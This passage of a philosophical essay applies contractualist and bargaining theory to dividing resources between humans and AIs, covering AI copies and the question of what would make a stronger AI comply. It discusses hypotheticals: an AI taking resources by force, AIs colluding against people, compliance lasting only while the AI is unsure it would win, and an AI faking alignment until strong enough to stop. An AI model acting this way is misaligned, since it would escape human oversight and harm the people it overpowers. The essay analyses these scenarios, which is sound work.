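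We could count the copies as one party. Salib and Goldstein do this when the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, because they would then act as a single decision-maker. This makes sense in a theory about bargaining, which depends on who can make or refuse a deal. It is harder to defend in an impartial theory if each copy has experiences of its own. If the person got 50 units, each copy would get about 5.6 and could complain that it had far less. Scanlon doesn't add up different people's complaints, but that wouldn't protect the person here, because each copy's complaint alone would be stronger than the person's.

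A better solution would be to limit copying. People could reasonably reject a principle that let another party increase its total share whenever it liked. We might therefore require anyone who makes a copy to support it from their own share. But the copies didn't choose to exist, and we don't let children starve because their parents can't afford to feed them. So the rule would have to stop the AI from making copies it couldn't support, rather than punish the copies afterwards.

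Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, though their reason is that a rapidly growing AI population could destroy the incentives for peace. The limits on copying AIs would have to apply to people as well. Otherwise a company could make nine obedient copies of its own AI, claim an equal share for each, and so gain power from a theory that is meant to keep power from affecting the shares.

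Equal standing doesn't always require equal shares. A copy might need only a little electricity to carry on its projects, while the person needs food and somewhere to live, so Scanlon would let the person ask for more than 10 units. A copy that needed more than the person could make the same argument.

### What would make a stronger AI comply?

If the AI can get 90 units alone, Nash's 95–5 split gives it 5 more than it would have without a deal, while an equal split would leave it with 40 less. Ann faced the same choice on a smaller scale when her fallback was 60, but other people could have restrained her. A sufficiently powerful AI might accept impartial terms only if it cared about impartiality. It would have a selfish reason to accept 95–5, but only until its fallback rose above 95.

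Other AIs might be able to restrain an AI that is much stronger than people. If several were about equally strong, each might want a general rule against taking property, for fear of being the next victim, and that rule could also protect people. But the AIs could instead agree to protect only one another, as slaveholders did. Whether the rule covered people would then depend on whether the AIs needed them or cared about them.

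An AI that wasn't sure it would win a conflict would also have a reason to keep its agreements. It might suspect that people were testing it or had defences it didn't know about. This could restrain the AI for some time, but it would become less cautious as it learned more. But uncertainty about the other side's strength can also cause wars, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein want to limit AIs' privacy.

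But people may be able to influence what the AI wants before the bargaining starts. Earlier contract theorists mostly had to take human motives as they found them. Barry thought most people already want to live by rules that others can freely accept, and his theory relied on that desire. AI developers could try to train the same desire into their systems. An AI with this desire would accept 50 units even though it could take 90, because it would want to be able to justify its share to people.

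Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and an AI that was only pretending might look the same until it was strong enough to stop. If the AI has equal standing, training it to be content with 5 units also raises a moral problem, because it would silence the AI's complaint without answering it, much like raising a slave to enjoy serving. Training it to care about justification is easier to defend, since impartial theorists ask the same of everyone. Such an AI could also ask people to justify how they had treated it when they were stronger.
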